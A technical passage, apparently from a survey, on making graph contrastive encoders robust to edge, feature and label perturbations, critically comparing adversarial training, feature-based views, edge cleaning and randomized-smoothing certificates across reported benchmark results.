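Views made by randomly dropping edges never contain the new edges that an attacker would insert. One remedy is to search for harmful changes during training and teach the encoder to withstand them. This turns training into a min-max problem, which In, Yoon and Park (2023), in *Similarity Preserving Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning*, write as follows. Let $(A^1,X^1)$ and $(A^2,X^2)$ be two random views, $f$ the encoder and $\mathcal L$ the contrastive loss. The inner problem is to find the changes to one view that raise the loss most:

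$$(\delta_A^*,\delta_X^*)=\arg\max_{\|\delta_A\|_0\le\Delta_A,\;\|\delta_X\|_0\le\Delta_X}\mathcal L\big(f(A^1+\delta_A,\,X^1+\delta_X),\;f(A^2,X^2)\big).$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts changed entries, so $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_X$ are budgets for edges and features. The changed graph is the adversarial view, and $Z^{\text{adv}}$ holds its representations. The outer problem is to choose encoder weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low on this view as well as on the random ones:

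$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L(Z^1,Z^2)+\lambda\,\mathcal L(Z^1,Z^{\text{adv}}).$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary contrastive training.

There are far too many combinations of edge changes to try them all, so the inner search uses gradients. If the loss has gradient $g$ with respect to an entry of the adjacency matrix, inserting that edge changes the loss by about $g$ and deleting it changes the loss by about $-g$. Suppose a missing edge has a gradient of 0.04 and two existing edges have gradients of −0.06 and 0.05. With a budget of two changes, the search inserts the missing edge and deletes the existing edge with gradient −0.06, raising the loss by about 0.10. It keeps the other existing edge because deleting it would lower the loss.

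One training step then looks like this:

1. Make two random views and compute their contrastive loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of both adjacency matrices, and add the two gradients.
3. Insert the missing edges with the largest positive sums and delete the existing edges with the most negative sums, up to the budget.
4. Encode the adversarial view and update the weights to lower both parts of the loss.

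The gradient step comes from CLGA, the poisoning attack of the previous section.

This training gives no guarantee against the worst perturbation, because the search may miss it. The budget also covers the whole graph and the loss averages over all nodes, so the search is unlikely to concentrate many changes on one node, as an attacker with a single target would. With a large budget, the search may change a node's surroundings so much that the node's class would change, and the outer step then trains the encoder to be over-robust.

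### Insertions, anchors and subgraphs

*Towards Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* introduced GROC, an early method of this kind. GROC modifies both of GRACE's views, first masking random features and then deleting and inserting edges according to their gradients. To limit computation, it trains on batches of ten anchor nodes and considers new edges only between an anchor and nodes near the other anchors. On Cora, this gives at most about 27,000 candidate edges, out of 3.7 million pairs of nodes. GROC temporarily adds all the candidates with tiny weights to compute their gradients, then keeps only the most harmful ones.

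Jovanović and colleagues tested GROC against Nettack, the targeted attack by Zügner and colleagues, on 40 nodes per graph. On Cora, after five changes per target, GROC still classified 37.5% of the targets correctly, compared with 23.5% for GRACE and 27.5% for a version of GRACE that chose deletions by gradient but made no insertions. This fits the earlier argument that training on deletions does little to protect against insertions, but GROC's small batches may also have contributed to the difference, since they leave each anchor with fewer negatives.

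However, GROC was less accurate than GRACE on the clean Cora graph (77.0% against 81.6%) and took about ten times as long to train. On CiteSeer, GROC led by 8.5 percentage points after two edge changes but had no lead after five (30.0% against 30.5%). The attack was not adaptive, since Nettack chose the edges using a separate GCN. An attacker with access to GROC's own gradients might have removed the advantage on Cora too.

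Xu and colleagues applied adversarial training to DGI instead. Their method, DGI-ADV, alternates between ordinary DGI training and adversarial training, depending on how vulnerable the representations currently are. One measure of vulnerability is the difference

$$I\big(G;f(G)\big)-I\big(G^p;f(G^p)\big),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $G^p$ is the perturbed graph. Zhu, Ai and colleagues (2023), in *Homophily-Driven Sanitation View for Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, interpret a small difference as a sign that the two sets of representations are close. That does not follow, since mutual information does not limit how far a representation moves.

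ARIEL, by Feng, Jing and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning with Information Regularization*, adds an adversarial view to GRACE's two random ones. At each step it samples a subgraph, so that the search fits in memory, and derives all three views from it. It also adds a penalty to stabilise training. With $\mathrm{sim}$ for similarity, $h_i$ for node $i$'s vector on the unperturbed subgraph and $h_i^1,h_i^2$ for its vectors in the two random views, the penalty depends on

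$$d_i = 2\,\mathrm{sim}(h_i^1,h_i^2)-\mathrm{sim}(h_i^1,h_i)-\mathrm{sim}(h_i^2,h_i).$$

Both views come from the same subgraph, so they should resemble it at least as much as they resemble each other. If the views have a similarity of 0.9 to each other but only 0.6 to the original subgraph, $d_i$ is 0.6 and the penalty applies. SIGNNAP has no such penalty. A longer paper, *ARIEL* (2022), extends the method to classifying whole graphs.

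### Do adversarial views erase feature similarity?

Yeonjun In and colleagues confirmed that gradient searches on GRACE mostly pick edges between nodes with few links and dissimilar features. Under adversarial training, the encoder learns to give a node the same vector with and without these dissimilar neighbours. The researchers argue that this makes the encoder lose information about which nodes have similar features.

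To test this, they linked each node to its ten nearest neighbours by features, then separately by representations, and measured the share of feature-based links that also appeared among the representation-based ones. Adding adversarial training to GRACE lowered this share at every attack strength they tried, though it also raised accuracy. They claim that an encoder could gain robustness without losing feature similarity, and would then perform even better.

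SP-AGCL uses four views: two random views, one adversarial view, and a nearest-neighbour graph, which links each node to those with the most similar features and ignores the original edges. The search for the adversarial view may hide features but not add them, to avoid disturbing which features occur together.

The table gives accuracy on Cora after an attack on a growing share of the edges. In the last column, the attack came before training. "Features only" is GRACE with an encoder that ignores edges.

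| Method | Clean | 5%, evasion | 15%, evasion | 25%, evasion | 25%, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 82.1% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 51.5% | 51.3% |
| DGI-ADV | 83.7% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% |
| ARIEL | 80.9% | 79.1% | 70.3% | 53.2% | 52.8% |
| SP-AGCL | 83.9% | 82.0% | 73.5% | 57.1% | 65.0% |
| Features only | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Under the strongest evasion attack, GRACE lost 30.6 percentage points, ARIEL 27.7 and SP-AGCL 26.8. Adversarial views prevented only a small part of the damage, and SP-AGCL's lead over ARIEL is within the spread between its runs. DGI-ADV did worse than GRACE from 15% upwards. The table omits plain DGI, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training helped that method.

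When an evasion attack targeted 25% of the edges, the encoder that ignored the edges beat all the others. On Pubmed, an attack on 5% of the edges was enough. The encoder scored 82.4% there from features alone, and SP-AGCL came closest at 81.9%. ARIEL scored below the features-only encoder even on the clean graph, at 81.2%.

The edges apparently came from running Metattack on a separate model. If so, these figures are also for a transfer attack. An adaptive test would be easy to run because the trained encoder is an ordinary GCN with usable gradients.

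### Agreement with a view that has no edges

SP-AGCL did better under poisoning than under evasion, by 7.9 points on Cora and 4.0 on CiteSeer, whereas GRACE's two results on Cora were practically equal. The nearest-neighbour view offers an explanation. Let $r$ be a node's vector in that view, which no change to the original edges can affect. If the node's vector $f(G)$ on the clean graph and its vector $f(G')$ on the attacked graph are both within $\varepsilon$ of $r$, then

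$$\|f(G')-f(G)\|\;\le\;\|f(G')-r\|+\|r-f(G)\|\;\le\;2\varepsilon.$$

In a poisoning attack, training runs on the attacked graph and pulls $f(G')$ towards $r$ directly. In an evasion attack, the encoder never trains on the attacked graph, so the loss doesn't ensure that $f(G')$ is close to $r$. The adversarial view helps only as far as it resembles the attack. The loss also acts on the output of a projection head, so it doesn't strictly bound distances between the representations themselves.

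The same inequality limits identifiability. Two nodes with identical features have the same $r$, so their representations can be at most $2\varepsilon$ apart even if their neighbourhoods are completely different. A smaller $\varepsilon$ therefore limits how much the encoder can learn from the graph.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, use a view without edges more directly. Their model, GCN-MLP, has two encoders. A GCN computes $z_s$ from the graph, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network, computes $z_f$ from the node's own features. Training maximises the average cosine between the two, with no random views and no negatives. The final representation is a weighted average,

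$$z=\beta z_s+(1-\beta)z_f,$$

with $\beta$ either fixed at 0.5 or tuned on validation data. Their motivation is noise reduction. If the errors in $z_s$ and $z_f$ are unrelated and equally large, averaging them shrinks the error by about 30%.

An attacker who changes only edges cannot affect $z_f$, so the representation moves by $\beta$ times the movement of $z_s$. This protects a prediction only if the features carry information about the class. Suppose $\beta=0.5$, the classifier uses the sign of $w\cdot z$, and an attack lowers $w\cdot z_s$ from 1 to −0.5. If the features also favour the correct class, with $w\cdot z_f=1$, the total drops from 1 to 0.25 and the label stays the same. If the features are uninformative, with $w\cdot z_f=0$, the total drops from 0.5 to −0.25 and the label flips, because averaging halves the margin as well as the movement.

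Cora's features are fairly weak on their own. GCN-MLP was 77.3% accurate on Cora without any attack, the lowest of the fourteen methods that Zhao and colleagues compared, while most of the others exceeded 80%. On Wisconsin, where linked pages mostly differ in class, it was the most accurate, at 85.3% against 79.4% for the runner-up.

Some nodes have misleading neighbours even without an attack. GCN-MLP correctly classified 54.1% of the Pubmed nodes whose neighbours all belong to other classes, compared with 43.4% for GraphACL, another contrastive method. On Cora, the figures were 39.1% for GCN-MLP and 36.3% for GraphACL.

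Unlike the other tests in this section, this one included an adaptive attack, PR-BCD, which used each model's own gradients to change edges and features together at a rate of 15%. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack. FROND is a robust network trained with labels, and Photo is a graph of 7,650 Amazon products.

| Graph | GCN-MLP | PolyGCL | FROND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 93.4%, 75.4% | 91.5%, 15.9% | 92.0%, 15.1% |
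| Texas | 78.4%, 67.0% | 72.4%, 53.5% | 74.9%, 65.1% |
| Wisconsin | 85.1%, 73.5% | 76.1%, 60.6% | 67.8%, 57.1% |
| Cornell | 73.8%, 52.2% | 43.8%, 36.8% | 63.2%, 43.8% |

The result on Photo is the best evidence so far that the choice of views can protect against an attacker who knows the model. On the three small graphs, whose test sets contain only 37 to 50 nodes, GCN-MLP was still the most accurate after the attack, but it lost slightly more percentage points than FROND on each. The measured loss also depends on how the attack searches for perturbations. PGD cut GCN-MLP's accuracy on Photo only to 90.6%, so 75.4% may not be the worst case either.

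It is unclear how much GCN-MLP uses the graph. Under each of four transfer or random attacks on Cornell's edges, its accuracy was exactly 73.78% with a spread of 5.68, the same as on the clean graph. This would happen if the classifier relied almost entirely on the features. If so, the adaptive attack may have done most of its damage on Cornell by changing features. An adaptive attack on the edges alone, with the MLP's own accuracy for comparison, would show whether GCN-MLP combines the graph and the features robustly or mostly ignores the graph.

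Zhao and colleagues left ARIEL out of the adaptive test, and their other results for it are hard to use. They report 50.9% for ARIEL on the clean CiteSeer graph, where In and colleagues got 76.7%, a gap large enough to suggest that Zhao and colleagues set ARIEL up poorly.

### When the features are damaged too

A view based only on features doesn't help if the features are wrong. In *Adversarial Contrastive Graph Masked AutoEncoder Against Graph Structure and Feature Dual Attacks*, Shen, Shen and Pan (2025) trained encoders on graphs with damage to both edges and features. They used Metattack on 25% of the edges and added random noise to the features at a rate of 50%.

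Like GraphMAE, ACGMAE hides some nodes' features and learns to reconstruct them. It also uses the gradient of the reconstruction loss to pick further features to hide, so that the encoder does not depend on only a few features. A contrastive loss then compares the attacked graph with a nearest-neighbour graph, treating a node and each of its neighbours as an additional positive pair. Since an attacker may have inserted some of those neighbours, ACGMAE groups the nodes into clusters and gives a neighbour little weight if it probably belongs to a different cluster.

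| Method | Cora, edges | Cora, features | Cora, both | Pubmed, edges | Pubmed, features | Pubmed, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 72.9% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 72.6% | 66.2% | 61.9% |
| ARIEL | 76.9% | 74.2% | 65.0% | 75.5% | 79.1% | 62.9% |
| SP-AGCL | 76.3% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| ACGMAE | 81.5% | 81.0% | 74.6% | 75.5% | 80.1% | 65.7% |

SP-AGCL's results on Pubmed show the risk of relying on features. With both kinds of damage, it was ten points less accurate than GRACE, which has no nearest-neighbour view. This is probably because noisy features put the wrong nodes next to each other in SP-AGCL's nearest-neighbour view, and training then pulls their representations together. On Cora, SP-AGCL was still 2.9 points more accurate than GRACE.

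ACGMAE's lead was largest on Cora with both kinds of damage, but uneven tuning and the lack of an adaptive attack weaken this result. Shen and colleagues tuned ACGMAE's settings but ran the other methods with their defaults, and the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues showed that differences in tuning alone can be worth many points. Metattack did not target ACGMAE, and the "feature attack" was random noise. An attacker who knew about the clustering could insert edges between nodes that probably share a cluster but belong to different classes.

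Attack strengths are hard to compare across papers, even when they look the same. With 25% of Cora's edges poisoned, Shen and colleagues report 72.9% for GRACE and 76.3% for SP-AGCL, while In and colleagues report 51.3% and 65.0%. The two GRACE results differ by more than any two methods do within either set of results, so a method's robustness score in one paper is little help in predicting how it would rank in another.

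### Removing suspicious edges

Adversarial training has a weakness against poisoning because the graph already contains harmful edges when training starts, and the adversarial view adds more. Zhu, Ai and colleagues argue that ARIEL therefore helps less as the attack gets stronger. Their method, GCHS, instead learns a view with fewer harmful edges.

GCHS learns a probability of keeping each edge and samples the cleaned view from these probabilities. Because a yes-or-no choice has no gradient, training uses a smooth approximation of the sampling to adjust the probabilities together with the encoder's weights. The training aims to make the cleaned graph more homophilous and the representations more informative about it. Measuring homophily normally requires class labels, which unsupervised training does not have, so GCHS uses the similarity of the nodes' raw features instead.

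Zhu, Ai and colleagues also choose how strongly to clean without using labels, stopping according to a score for how well the graph splits into groups with few links between them. Most other methods in this section tune their settings on labelled validation nodes, which an unsupervised method would not have in practice.

In tests with Metattack and CLGA on six graphs, GCHS outperformed seven other methods in nearly all cases. Neither attack was adaptive, since Metattack uses a GCN as its surrogate model and CLGA uses GCA. Adaptive attacks are a particular concern for GCHS because it removes edges by feature similarity. Jaccard-GCN does this with a fixed rule, and an adaptive attack evaded it by inserting only edges between similar nodes. GCHS's learned rule is harder to predict, but it too would probably keep an edge between two similar nodes of different classes. Cleaning by homophily would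 also remove useful edges from graphs with little homophily, such as Wisconsin.

### Measuring movement during training

The methods described so far reduce a loss on perturbed views but do not measure how much the representations move. ASPECT-S, which Li and colleagues propose as an extension of ASPECT for unstable graphs, measures this movement and uses the result.

ASPECT runs two graph filters. The low-frequency filter keeps what a node shares with its neighbours, and the high-frequency filter keeps the differences. A small network then chooses a weight $m_v$ for each node:

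$$z_v=m_v\,z_{L,v}+(1-m_v)\,z_{H,v}.$$

If a perturbation can move the two parts by at most $d_{L,v}$ and $d_{H,v}$, and the weight $m_v$ stays fixed, the representation moves by at most $m_v d_{L,v}+(1-m_v)d_{H,v}$. Giving more weight to the part that moves less can therefore make a node's representation more stable.

ASPECT-S searches for changes to edges and features that raise a contrastive loss between the perturbed parts and the clean representation. The search also favours changes that make the low-frequency part less smooth relative to the high-frequency part. ASPECT-S then records how far each part moved and combines this with the part's ordinary contrastive loss into a cost $b$. Training steers the weight towards

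$$\tilde m_v=\frac{e^{-b_{L,v}/\tau_g}}{e^{-b_{L,v}/\tau_g}+e^{-b_{H,v}/\tau_g}},$$

where $\tau_g$ controls how sharply the weight reacts. If the costs are 0.2 for the low-frequency part and 0.8 for the high-frequency part, and $\tau_g=1$, the target weight is 0.65. The search looks for damaging changes without finding the true maximum, so the recorded distances are estimates and the inequality gives no guarantee.

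In Li and colleagues' test with masked features and attacked edges, ASPECT-S lost an average of 6.5% of its accuracy, compared with 11.0% for ASPECT, 9.2% for ARIEL and 9.1% for plain DGI. ARIEL was no less sensitive than DGI even though it trains on adversarial views and DGI does not, but it remained more accurate on all six graphs. RDGI, which Li and colleagues class among the robust and adversarial methods, lost 10.0%.

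The measured distances seem to matter more than the adversarial view. On perturbed Pubmed, ASPECT reached 82.4% accuracy and ASPECT-S 84.9%. When Li and colleagues kept the adversarial training but left the distances out of the target weight, accuracy fell to 82.0%, no better than ASPECT. Results vary by about one point between runs, so this is suggestive but not conclusive.

The attack was not adaptive, because Metattack used one fixed stand-in model for all methods and the feature masking was random. An attacker who knew ASPECT-S could target the network that chooses the weights, which ASPECT-S holds fixed during its own search. If a perturbation shifts a node's weight towards its less stable part, the representation can move further than the two parts' distances suggest. Li and colleagues report only accuracy after the attack, although their method computes the distances that would show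 how far the representations moved.

### Poisoned labels

Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026) also combine contrastive and adversarial training in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, but their attacker changes some of the training labels and leaves the edges and features unchanged.

CoLAT trains a separate contrastive encoder to find nodes whose labels don't fit their surroundings. For two linked nodes with the same label, its loss is $1-z_i\cdot z_j$, which pulls them together. For linked nodes with different labels, it is $\max(0,\,z_i\cdot z_j-\gamma)$, which pushes them apart until their cosine falls to $\gamma$. If a node has a cosine of 0.9 with all its neighbours and shares their label, its average loss is 0.1. If an attacker then changes its label and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the average rises to 0.4. CoLAT picks the nodes with the highest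 averages, gives each the label that most increases the classifier's loss, trains the classifier on the result and repeats. When there are only two classes, changing an already corrupted label restores the correct one.

Bissessur and colleagues report higher accuracy than existing defences at various attack strengths. The attacks came from earlier work and used simplified stand-ins for the network, so they were not adaptive either. An attacker who knew about the detector could give a group of linked nodes the same wrong label, so each would look consistent with its neighbours.

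Even a successful adaptive test would not be evidence of stability in the sense used here, because poisoning the labels does not change the encoder's input. An encoder such as SIGNNAP or GRACE trains without labels, so poisoned labels can affect only the classifier trained on top of its representations.

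## Can stability be guaranteed?

Even if one attack fails, a stronger one might succeed. A certificate for a given node proves that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the result. The worst-case bounds for graph filters could serve as certificates in principle, but they were too loose to be informative about deleting a typical edge on Cora. Randomised smoothing is more successful. It changes how the network makes predictions by randomly perturbing the input many times, classifying each version and returning the most common answer. *EvA* (2025) explains that the resulting guarantee holds for any classifier, because the proof treats the classifier as a black box.

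### Voting over thinned graphs

Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, were the first to apply this idea to contrastive encoders. Their method, RES (Randomized Edgedrop Smoothing), predicts a node's class in three steps:

1. Delete each edge independently with probability $\beta$, and repeat this to get, for example, 200 thinned copies of the graph.
2. Run the trained encoder and a linear classifier on each copy.
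3. Return the class with the most votes.

Suppose an attacker adds $k$ edges. With probability $\beta^k$ the random deletions remove all of them, and what remains is an ordinary thinned copy of the clean graph. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a thinned copy of the clean graph leads to the winning class, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The attack can lower $p_A$ by at most $1-\beta^k$ and raise $p_B$ by at most the same amount. The winner therefore stays the same if the vote margin satisfies

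$$p_A-p_B>2\Delta,\qquad \Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{d}{e}}{\binom{d+k}{e}}\,\beta^k.$$

Lin and colleagues prove this condition, where $d$ is the number of edges around the node and $e$ is the number that survive the deletions. In the best case no edge survives, so the fraction is 1 and $\Delta$ is $1-\beta^k$, as in the argument above. If one edge out of four survives and the attacker adds one, the fraction is 4/5, which raises $\Delta$ from 0.1 to 0.28 at $\beta=0.9$. The fraction is the chance that the surviving edges include none of the attacker's. It is unnecessary because the deletions are independent, so $\beta^k$ already covers that chance. Including it makes the certificate more cautious than necessary, but not wrong.

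The margin cannot exceed 1, so even a unanimous vote is safe only while $\beta^k$ is above one half. The table shows what this condition allows and how much of the graph the network still uses. Nodes in Cora have four links on average.

| $\beta$ | Most added edges that RES can certify | Chance that a node with four links keeps any of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 13 | 19% |
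| 0.999 | 692 | 0.4% |

Certifying hundreds of edges is possible only if the network can almost never use an edge. At $\beta=0.999$ the vote is nearly the same as that of a classifier that ignores the graph, and Lin and colleagues found that certified accuracy at this setting hardly depended on the number of added edges.

In practice the limits are a little lower, because RES must estimate the margin from a finite number of votes. With 200 votes, seven classes and 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote establishes a margin of only about 0.91. The limits then drop from 6 to 5 edges and from 692 to 609.

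In the main result, on OGB-arXiv, RES applied to GRACE classified 43.96% of the test papers correctly with a certificate against any ten added edges. With 40 classes and 200 votes, this requires $\beta$ above 0.94. At $\beta=0.95$, a paper with 14 links, about the average on this graph, loses all of them in roughly half the copies. In a separate experiment without any attack, RES was 65.2% accurate on the same graph.

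### What the certificate covers

Lin and colleagues state their theorem only for added edges. The argument also covers deleted edges if one uses the simpler $\Delta=1-\beta^k$, because an edge that the attacker deletes would have been missing from a thinned copy with probability $\beta$ anyway. It does not cover changed features, because they remain in every copy.

The theorem does not start from class labels, which contrastive training doesn't have. It starts from the probability that a node $v$ counts as a positive sample of another node $v^+$, which Lin and colleagues derive from the cosine similarity $s$ of their representations:

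$$\Pr = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{1-s}{a}\right)^{\sigma}\right].$$

This is a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values such as the distance to the nearest of many negatives. The constants $a$ and $\sigma$ are fitted to the closest samples. The derivation assumes a very large number of representations drawn independently from one distribution. Nodes in a graph share neighbours, so their representations are not independent. The formula is therefore a modelling assumption that the encoder is not guaranteed to satisfy.

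A further theorem is meant to extend the guarantee to classification. According to it, a classifier will give the highest probability to a node's correct class if the node is more similar to its positive sample than to every negative one. This is false for linear classifiers. Suppose the representations form four tight clusters at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on a circle, with the first and third in class A and the other two in class B. Every node is closest to nodes of its own class, but no straight line separates A from B.

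Lin and colleagues compute their reported certificates without relying on either theorem. They train a linear classifier on labelled nodes, count how often it assigns a test node to its correct class across the thinned copies, and use these counts for $p_A$ and $p_B$. The result is an ordinary smoothing certificate for the encoder and classifier together. It is sound, up to the stated confidence, but it applies to one labelled task and would have to be recomputed for another.

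It also guarantees a label and not a representation. The same argument would yield a guarantee for representations if one averaged the vectors from the thinned copies instead of counting votes. If all vectors have length 1, two of them are at most 2 apart, and the copies of the clean and attacked graphs differ with probability at most $1-\beta^k$. The average vector $\bar f$ therefore satisfies

$$\|\bar f(G')-\bar f(G)\|\le 2\,(1-\beta^k).$$

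At $\beta=0.9$, changing one edge could move a node's representation by at most 0.2, and changing five could move it by at most 0.82. This would meet the first section's definition of stability, with a known constant, but the same bound would also hold for an encoder with random weights.

### How much does contrastive training contribute?

Lin and colleagues note that their theorem holds however the encoder is trained. Training affects the guarantee only by changing the margin. The more consistently an encoder handles thinned graphs, the more edges the vote can certify. RES therefore also deletes edges with probability $\beta$ from one of the two contrastive views during training.

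RES was also tested against actual attacks. The table gives the accuracy of GRACE with and without RES, before and after the PR-BCD attack changed the graph at a rate of 10%. Coauthor-Physics is a network of physicists.

| Graph | GRACE, clean and attacked | GRACE with RES, clean and attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.1%, 75.8% | 79.7%, 78.5% |
| Pubmed | 79.5%, 73.2% | 79.5%, 78.8% |
| Coauthor-Physics | 94.0%, 89.2% | 94.7%, 94.1% |
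| OGB-arXiv | 65.1%, 55.7% | 65.2%, 58.3% |

On Cora, RES leads by 2.7 percentage points after the attack, but it already led by 2.6 points before it, so the gain is more in accuracy than in robustness. Pubmed and Coauthor-Physics provide better evidence of robustness, since RES prevented most of the loss there. It also helped BGRL, which lost 8.3 points on Pubmed without RES and 0.6 with it.

The attacks were not adaptive, though, because Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the model's architecture. GRACE lost only 1.3 points on Cora here, whereas GCA, a closely related method, lost 17.5 points to the adaptive version of PR-BCD in experiments by Guerranti and colleagues, with half the attack budget. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could average the gradients over many thinned copies of the graph and choose edges that do harm even if only a few of them survive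 the thinning.

The largest differences came from attacks that inject new nodes. With as many fake nodes as targets, the TDGIA attack cut GRACE's accuracy on Cora from 77.1% to 22.4%, while accuracy with RES was still 78.7% under attack. RES helped much less on OGB-arXiv, where accuracy dropped to 46.9% with RES and 40.3% with GRACE alone. Smoothing deletes 90% of all edges, which removes most of the links to the fake nodes, so it should help a lot with any encoder.

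When Lin and colleagues kept the voting but left the additional deletions out of training, accuracy fell on Cora and OGB-arXiv at every $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.9, with and without an attack. Training on GRACE's usual views evidently does not prepare an encoder for graphs that have lost most of their edges. Removing all edges at test time also did worse than RES at $\beta=0.9$, so the few edges that RES keeps were still useful.

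A variant of RES replaced the edge deletions with random flips, which add edges as well as remove them. Under a Nettack attack with a budget of three, the variant was at most 27% accurate on Cora, compared with 79.4% for RES. The comparison is unfair to random flips because the lowest flip rate tested was 10%, which adds some 366,000 edges to Cora's 5,429. A rate of 0.01% would have added about 366.

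None of these experiments includes an encoder trained with labels on equally thinned graphs, so they cannot show whether contrastive training produces larger margins than ordinary training. So far, the certificates are evidence for smoothing and for training on the noise it uses, but not for the contrastive loss. Later work on smoothing has set the training objective aside. *AuditVotes* (2025) instead gets better certificates for node classifiers by repairing each randomised graph before classifying it.

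### Bounding the contrastive objective over all views

A guarantee from contrastive training itself would have to cover every view the loss might sample. Yu and colleagues pursue such a guarantee with POT (Provable Training), which uses the node compactness described earlier to measure how well a node meets the contrastive goal in the worst pair of views.

Part of the unevenness between nodes comes from degree. On two social networks, BlogCatalog and Flickr, average compactness rose with degree under GRACE's uniform drop rate. Under GCA's varying rates, it first fell with degree and then rose slightly. GRACE's objective is therefore hardest to satisfy in the worst case for low-degree nodes, which are also the nodes that a single edge can move furthest.

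POT turns an estimate $c_i$ of each node's compactness into a penalty and adds it to the contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal L_{\text{InfoNCE}}+\kappa\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{-c_i}\right).$$

Yu and colleagues average the penalty over the two views and set $\kappa$ between 0.05 and 0.5. A node with $c_i=-1$ adds 1.31 to the sum and a node with $c_i=1$ adds 0.31, so training concentrates on the nodes with the lowest $c_i$.

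The method for estimating $c_i$ first gives each entry of the GCN's matrix a range. Suppose two linked nodes have four links each, and a view may drop up to two links from each node. In the normalisation that Yu and colleagues use, the entry for the link between them is normally 1/4. It becomes 0 if the view drops that link and rises to 1/2 if the view instead drops two other links from each node. The method then replaces the non-linear function $\sigma$ with straight lines that bound it from above and below, which makes the whole encoder easy to bound. The extra computation grows with the size of the graph at the same rate as running the encoder.

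This procedure guarantees less than the word "provable" implies. The final formula still contains the matrix entries of one particular view, so it gives a lower bound for that view only. A bound for the worst view would require a further minimisation over all the entries. The ranges for the second layer also treat the first layer's output as fixed, although it changes with the view. Finally, Yu and colleagues point out that fixing one view of the pair while the other varies can only overstate the true compactness.

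The penalty also depends on vector length. The formula rescales the counterpart's vector to length 1 but not the node's own, so doubling the length of every vector doubles $c_i$ without making any node more stable. For a node with $c_i=0.5$, this would lower the penalty from 0.47 to 0.31. Some of the rise in compactness that Yu and colleagues observed during training may come from longer vectors.

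POT's accuracy gains were all measured on intact graphs, and the largest was four points, for GCA on CiteSeer (from 65.0% to 69.0%). Yu and colleagues did not attack any of the encoders or report how many nodes would have a certificate. POT is best understood as a penalty that gives more weight to badly trained nodes.

### Limiting instability during training

Instead of rewarding stability and hoping for enough of it, one can set a limit and require training to respect it. Cerviño, Ruiz and Ribeiro (2021), in *Training Stable Graph Neural Networks Through Constrained Learning*, do this for networks trained with known answers. They minimise the ordinary loss $\ell$ subject to the condition that perturbing the graph raises it by no more than a chosen amount on average:

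$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(\text{perturbed graph})-\ell(\text{clean graph})\big]\le C\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the perturbation and $C$ the desired stability constant. Training minimises a mixture of the two losses, with weight $1-\lambda$ on the clean graph and $\lambda$ on perturbed ones. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0 and changes after each pass through the data. In their experiment the permitted increase was 0.05. If the measured increase is 0.15, the limit is exceeded by 0.10, and $\lambda$ rises by 0.005. When the network meets the limit with room to spare, $\lambda$ falls again.

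They used film ratings, as Gama and colleagues had, and perturbed the graph linking similar films by random relative errors. Training used perturbations of size 0.2. The table gives the prediction error on new ratings.

| Network | No perturbation | Size 0.2 | Size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, ordinary training | 0.863 | 0.874 | 1.018 |
| One layer, with the limit | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.939 |
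| Two layers, ordinary training | 0.858 | 1.123 | 2.033 |
| Two layers, with the limit | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.950 |

For two layers, the limit has a large effect on stability without reducing accuracy. With ordinary training, the deeper network was much less stable than the shallow one, and the limit removed nearly all of that difference.

The condition still doesn't bound how far any output moves. If the true rating is 4, a prediction can jump from 3 to 5 without changing the loss. The condition also averages over users and random perturbations, so it can hold even when a few cases are very unstable. Cerviño and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets close to the best solution, but the proof assumes that training nearly minimises the mixed loss at each value of $\lambda$, which nobody can check for a neural network.

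A contrastive method could apply the same idea without labels by scaling all node vectors to length 1 and limiting the average distance between a node's clean and perturbed vectors. InfoNCE gives almost no further reward for stability once positive pairs are much more similar than negative ones. With a limit, training would keep reducing the average distance until the network met the limit. The network would then be stable on average under the kind of noise used in training.

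### A stable target for an unstable encoder

Another proposal is to train the encoder to agree with a stable summary of the graph. In *Cheeger–Hodge Contrastive Learning for Structurally Robust Graph Representation Learning*, Zhao, Li and Qu (2026) compute this summary, a short list of numbers called the signature, from each graph's structure. Their method, CHCL, represents whole graphs such as molecules, not single nodes. They write that CHCL has a Lipschitz stability guarantee, which would mean that its output changes at most in proportion to the change in the graph.

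The first half of the signature comes from $\lambda_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian. $\lambda_2$ is 0 if the graph is disconnected and small if cutting a few edges would disconnect it. CHCL fills this half with evenly spaced numbers between $\lambda_2/2$ and $\sqrt{2\lambda_2}$, the Cheeger inequality's lower and upper bounds on how hard the graph is to cut in two. The second half consists of the smallest eigenvalues of the 1-Hodge Laplacian, a matrix with one row per edge that records which edges share nodes and triangles.

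The main text states no Lipschitz bound, but part of one is easy to derive. The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix never move further than the operator norm of the change to the matrix, so $\lambda_2$ is stable, but its square root is not stable near zero. If $\lambda_2$ falls from 0.02 to 0, $\sqrt{2\lambda_2}$ falls from 0.2 to 0, ten times as far. The formal definition avoids this by requiring $\lambda_2$ to stay above some positive $\delta$, which excludes every disconnected graph. Losing any four bonds disconnects a molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds, and training drops edges at random to create its views. The Hodge half needs a separate argument, because removing an edge changes the size of its matrix.

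Even a complete proof for the signature would not cover the encoder. The training loss is a sum of two contrastive losses:

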